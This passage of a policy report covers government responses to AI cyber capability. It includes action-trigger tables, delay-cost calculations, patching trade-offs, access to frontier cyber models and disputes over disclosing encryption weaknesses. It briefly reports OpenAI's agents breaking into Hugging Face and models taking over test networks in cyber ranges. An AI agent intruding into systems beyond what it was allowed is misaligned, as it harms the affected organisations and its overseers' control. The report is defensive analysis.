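| A model takes over a hardened network that nobody is defending | Give administrators log-in keys that a fake website can't steal, and watch essential networks day and night | The agency and the ministries | 90 days | December 2026 |
| A model does so against active defenders | Run each essential service for two days without its main computers | Power, water and hospital operators | 30 days | No published result known |
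| A credible warning about encryption in wide use | List where the government uses it, and buy only systems in which it can be replaced | The government's chief information officer | 90 days | December 2026 |

Under this scheme, the UK institute's Zero Energy result of 1 December would give the ministries until 1 March 2027 to change how administrators log in. The result also shows that monitoring has to be continuous, because the fastest attack took just over five hours. A team that reads its alerts at nine each morning could easily find that the attacker had finished overnight.

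A trigger should fire on a model's first success, because attackers can try many times. Even if a model fails every attempt in a small test, that is weak reassurance, because a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. The agency could therefore start preparing when a model gets two-thirds of the way through a range, as Claude Mythos Preview did on average in April.

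The official named in the table also needs the money and legal authority to act before the trigger is reached. Otherwise, reaching it only starts a discussion about whether to act. Some precautions shouldn't wait for a trigger. Every essential service needs backups that an intruder can't reach from the main network, and staff who have practised restoring them.

Some results will never become public. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported for Axios that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and cyber-defence agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than outsiders knew and occasionally slows them. A foreign government that waited for a published score could act too late, so it should also review its defences every three months, even if nothing has been published.

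### How much a delay costs

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every d months, then during a delay of t months it grows by a factor of

growth = 2^(t/d)

The table applies this to five delays, using METR's latest doubling time for software (3.6 months) and two of the UK institute's earlier ones for cyber (4.7 and 8 months).

| Delay | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 8 months |
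|---|---|---|---|
| 7-day patching deadline | 1.05 times | 1.03 times | 1.02 times |
| 30-day patching deadline | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Six-month wait for access to a model | 3.2 times | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 12-month procurement | 10 times | 6 times | 3 times |
| Three-year replacement of an old system | 1,000 times | 200 times | 23 times |

Suppose a ministry orders a monitoring tool when models can finish tasks that take a person one working day, and the tool takes a year to arrive. By then, models could finish two-week tasks at the fastest rate in the table, or three-day tasks at the slowest. In either case, the ministry should sign a contract that lets it change the tool's software during the year. If the length of tasks models can finish doubled only every two years, it would grow by a factor of just 1.4 over the year, and ordinary procurement would probably keep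 up.

No one knows whether the trend will last three years, so the ministry shouldn't plan around the figure of 1,000. But even 23 times is too high to justify leaving an old system exposed while its replacement is being built. The ministry should cut the system off from the internet and the office network now, and replace it later.

The two patching deadlines hardly change as AI cyber capability grows. A 30-day deadline is dangerous because attackers can use a flaw during those 30 days, and the Five Eyes agencies warn that AI is shortening the time attackers need. The agency should record how soon after disclosure attackers use new flaws against its own country, and base the deadline on that record.

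These calculations assume a constant growth rate and treat software tasks as a guide to hacking. They also measure the length of tasks and not the harm done, so a tenfold rise doesn't mean ten times as many break-ins. The assumption most likely to mislead is that attackers have the best models. Many will rely on open-weight models, which the UK institute found were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tests. A defender with early access to a closed model can use that gap:

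head start = open-weight lag − wait for access − time needed to fix the flaws

If attackers get a similar model after a lag of seven months, a defender with immediate access who needs three months for repairs finishes four months before them. If the defender waits six months for access, attackers get the model two months before the repairs are finished. With the same wait and a lag of four months, they get it five months before. The doubling time doesn't affect these results. Slower progress would make each lost month matter less, but the defender would still be late if the lag stayed the same.

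OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint from October 2026, calls this period the "defender's window". It recommends that governments strengthen public institutions, help modernise cyber defences and impose security duties on frontier developers, companies that host models, companies that build products on them, and users. OpenAI has an interest in these proposals because it sells models for cyber defence, and duties on hosts would also fall on services that run competing open-weight models. OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face three months earlier, an incident the blueprint discusses. The duties may still be sensible, but a government should ask its own agency what each would cost and whom it would protect before adopting them.

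### The cost of patching in a hurry

Fast patching can itself take a service down. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. The company withdrew it after about 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. CrowdStrike said the cause was an error in threat-detection data, not a cyberattack. A security patch released without enough testing can fail in the same way. CrowdStrike later committed to releasing threat-detection updates in stages.

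An agency can estimate whether to test a patch first. Testing is worthwhile if

fall in outage risk × cost of an outage > daily risk of a break-in × days of testing × cost of a break-in

Suppose an agency could test a security patch for two days before installing it, and that testing would cut the chance of a $1 million outage from 2% to 0.5%, saving $15,000 on average. Suppose also that a break-in through the unpatched flaw would cost $2 million. If attackers have a 0.2% chance per day of breaking in, the two-day delay costs $8,000 on average, so the agency should test first. If AI tools raise the daily chance to 0.5%, the delay costs $20,000 on average and the agency should patch at once. These figures are invented and real ones would be rough, but the comparison shows why a testing period that made sense in 2024 may now be too long.

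The agency can reduce both risks by patching in stages. It might update 1% of its machines, wait a few hours, update the next 10%, and keep a tested way to undo the change. This is harder with a computer that controls a water pump. According to the security company SOCRadar, OpenAI advises organisations to use compensating controls where a patch could disrupt an essential service. For example, a water company might disconnect the pump's computer from the office network and install the patch at the next planned shutdown.

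### Who gets the strongest models first

Developers sometimes give a model with strong hacking abilities to selected defenders before everyone else, so they can find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. People disagree about how many defenders to include.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan published in April, argues for wider access on the grounds that criminals will use whatever tools they can get, similar abilities will almost certainly spread worldwide, and limiting the best models to a very small group leaves most defenders without them. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, has several tiers, and users must accept more vetting and monitoring for more powerful or permissive models. Small hospitals and water utilities, which often can't operate such models themselves, would get help through security companies and other intermediaries.

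The argument for restricting access is that someone who steals a hospital's password could use the model to find flaws, just as the hospital does. Wider access also increases the number of people who might misuse the model, and it earns OpenAI more money. But OpenAI can monitor and close accounts, whereas nobody can recall stolen weights. Wide access through accounts is therefore fairly safe, provided that someone checks who the users are and what they do.

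NATO's core institutions already have OpenAI's advanced cyber models and have used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. A month's use at that level would cover 3,000 attempts at a cyber range, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Only four of the Network's ten members (Canada, France, the UK and the US) belong to NATO. The other members may get access separately, since OpenAI also works with individual allied cyber agencies.

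Governments can restrict access too. In June 2026 the US barred foreign nationals from using one of Anthropic's Claude models, according to GKToday's *Five Eyes Warns of AI Cybersecurity Risks*. GKToday is an Indian general-knowledge site and a second-hand source, so affected governments should check the decision's exact terms. If the report is right, even a close ally could lose a defensive tool at short notice.

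A country without early access to a restricted AI model still gets part of the benefit. If a company in Seattle uses the model to find a flaw in a popular operating system, computers in Nairobi get the resulting update too. But nobody in Seattle is likely to check Kenya's tax portal for flaws. The update can also create a danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. A country that patches slowly may therefore end up worse off because of someone else's early access.

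A country without access to the best closed models has three reasonable options. It can patch common software quickly, which requires no special model. It can hire a supplier with access to those models to examine local software. It can also run an open-weight model on its own code. That model will be some months behind the best closed one, but so are the models many attackers use.

Access also achieves little if nobody can repair the flaws the model finds. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* describes a recent effort in which more than 250 people found, checked and fixed flaws in the company's own systems. A regional hospital might have three people for the same job, and a list of 400 unrepaired flaws would help any intruder who found it. It makes sense to start with the organisations that maintain widely used software, because one repair there protects thousands of others.

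### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

OpenAI argues in *Defense Factory* that defenders have built-in advantages because they can give an agent direct access to their own source code and use frontier models while attackers use open-weight ones. It illustrates this with curves that show defensive ability catching up with the frontier, but says they are neither measurements nor forecasts. OpenAI also notes that marking a repair complete in its records doesn't mean anyone independently checked it.

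In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They expected more attacks, and more complex ones, but also wrote that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Many of the signatories sell security products. The list in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* consists mostly of technology, security and financial companies. It includes no hospital or water utility, although the letter names both among the likely victims.

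The range results don't settle the question either, because nobody was defending those networks. The *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* experiment comes closer because it added defending agents, which significantly lowered the attackers' success. But it was a simulation, so the defenders didn't face practical constraints such as having to persuade a hospital to switch off a scanner for an afternoon.

OpenAI's two advantages apply fully to a software company with its own code, early access to models and the ability to update its product overnight, but a council running a 15-year-old payroll system has none of these. AI therefore probably helps the best defenders more than it helps their attackers, and helps the worst defenders less than it helps theirs. A government can find out which group its own organisations belong to by recording how many days they took to fix each serious flaw and how many days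 attackers took to start using it. If the fixes usually take longer, the attackers are ahead of those organisations, whatever the balance elsewhere.

### Disclosing weaknesses in encryption

A developer can fix a flaw in a program with an update, but fixing a flaw in the mathematics of an encryption method requires replacing the method in every device that uses it, which can take years. It therefore matters a great deal who learns of the flaw and when. In 2026, AI companies handled three sets of findings in different ways.

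| Finding | Effect on systems in use | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| July: attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher | None | Anthropic published the details |
| November: advances against lattices, the mathematics behind two new encryption standards | No practical break | Anthropic shared them privately, then published them on 30 November |
| Announced in December: weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet | No immediate threat to the public | Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government and withheld their methods |

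The first row comes from Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The second comes from Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026), which describes the private sharing and argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting.

The third led to a dispute. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the US testing centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all of them did. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had requested a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't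 slowing AI*). Both accounts could be accurate if another part of the administration made the request.

Three days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that does not mention a pause. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and began adding safeguards to stop models from helping develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

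The statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner who had argued against slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports coordinating with security agencies and delaying the publication of dangerous discoveries. But she opposes delaying the discoveries themselves, because mathematical ideas won't stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though a panic about encryption could help or hurt its sales.

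Both sides accept some secrecy and mainly disagree about what a pause would achieve. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which is evidence for Goldwasser's view, since a third could do the same. But both companies have unusually strong models, and a rival might need many more months, which defenders could use. Defenders learn what to replace when laboratories look for weaknesses, but turning a weakness into a working attack creates something worth stealing. A government could reasonably ask laboratories to keep looking for weaknesses and to get its agreement before they start building attacks.

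Other governments also have to decide how far to trust a warning whose details they can't see. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) explains that a complete attack, such as the one on HAWK, is easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A subtler improvement may need scarce experts to verify it, even when it comes with a computer-checked proof, because they have to confirm that the proof addresses the right claim. When the method is secret, outsiders can't make either check. They have to rely on the agencies, on the two companies' separate discoveries, and on both companies' decision to move their own systems to new encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

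#### What a ministry should do about it

The NSA acted on the finding on 2 December, telling operators of US national security systems to list where they use public-key encryption, update the systems that manage their keys, identify equipment that can't be updated, and move web connections to a newer protocol (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). From 1 January 2027, new purchases for these systems must use post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. An executive order earlier in 2026 had already moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030.

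Part of the urgency comes from spies who collect encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later. The NSA warned that this was already happening (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years and it needs four years to change its encryption. The old encryption must then hold for 24 years, because records sent on the last day before the change still need 20 years of secrecy. The hospital should therefore start with the connections that carry its longest-lived secrets.

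The November advances concern the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the post-quantum standards that the US government wants people to move to, and Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. Otto links the NSA's warning to this research, but according to the joint statement, the weaknesses behind the warning are unrelated to the research and do not affect the new standards. Goldwasser says the new quantum attack would need astronomical resources. Moving to the new standards therefore still makes sense, as long as the ministry buys equipment that lets it replace the method again.

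The British cyber agency's advice is less urgent than its American counterpart's. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but recommended a "measured approach" for most others. A ministry that hasn't isolated its old servers is probably at greater risk from an ordinary break-in next month than from broken encryption.

### Help for poorer countries

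Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor told Otto that changing encryption will be hardest for critical infrastructure and other organisations with little money or staff. The same is true of every action in the trigger table. The Five Eyes statement calls on leaders to give their cyber teams resources, but this does little to help governments that don't have them.

The largest offer is from a company, OpenAI, which in September 2026 committed $1 billion to subsidised access to its cyber models, training, technical support and partnerships, in the US and internationally (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). The programme has an American branch covering water, electricity, local government and banking. OpenAI's *Daybreak* describes the $1 billion as credits, which cost a company less to give than cash because it sets the price of its own product. Credits also create future customers,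 and a water company that builds its defences around OpenAI's models could face a large bill when its credits run out.

The offer could still be valuable. Before accepting, a government should ask how much is reserved for countries outside the US, how long the credits last, whether the models work on the old equipment its utilities use, and who will install the repairs. If the company offers a choice, training and technical support are probably more useful than extra tokens, because most small utilities will run short of staff before they use up their credits.

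Richer governments could pay for engineers to examine the tax portals, health records and payment systems that no foreign company has a reason to check. The engineers could use an open-weight model or donated credits, then stay to help install the fixes. Ten engineers at $80,000 each would cost $800,000 a year, or $80,000 for each of ten countries.
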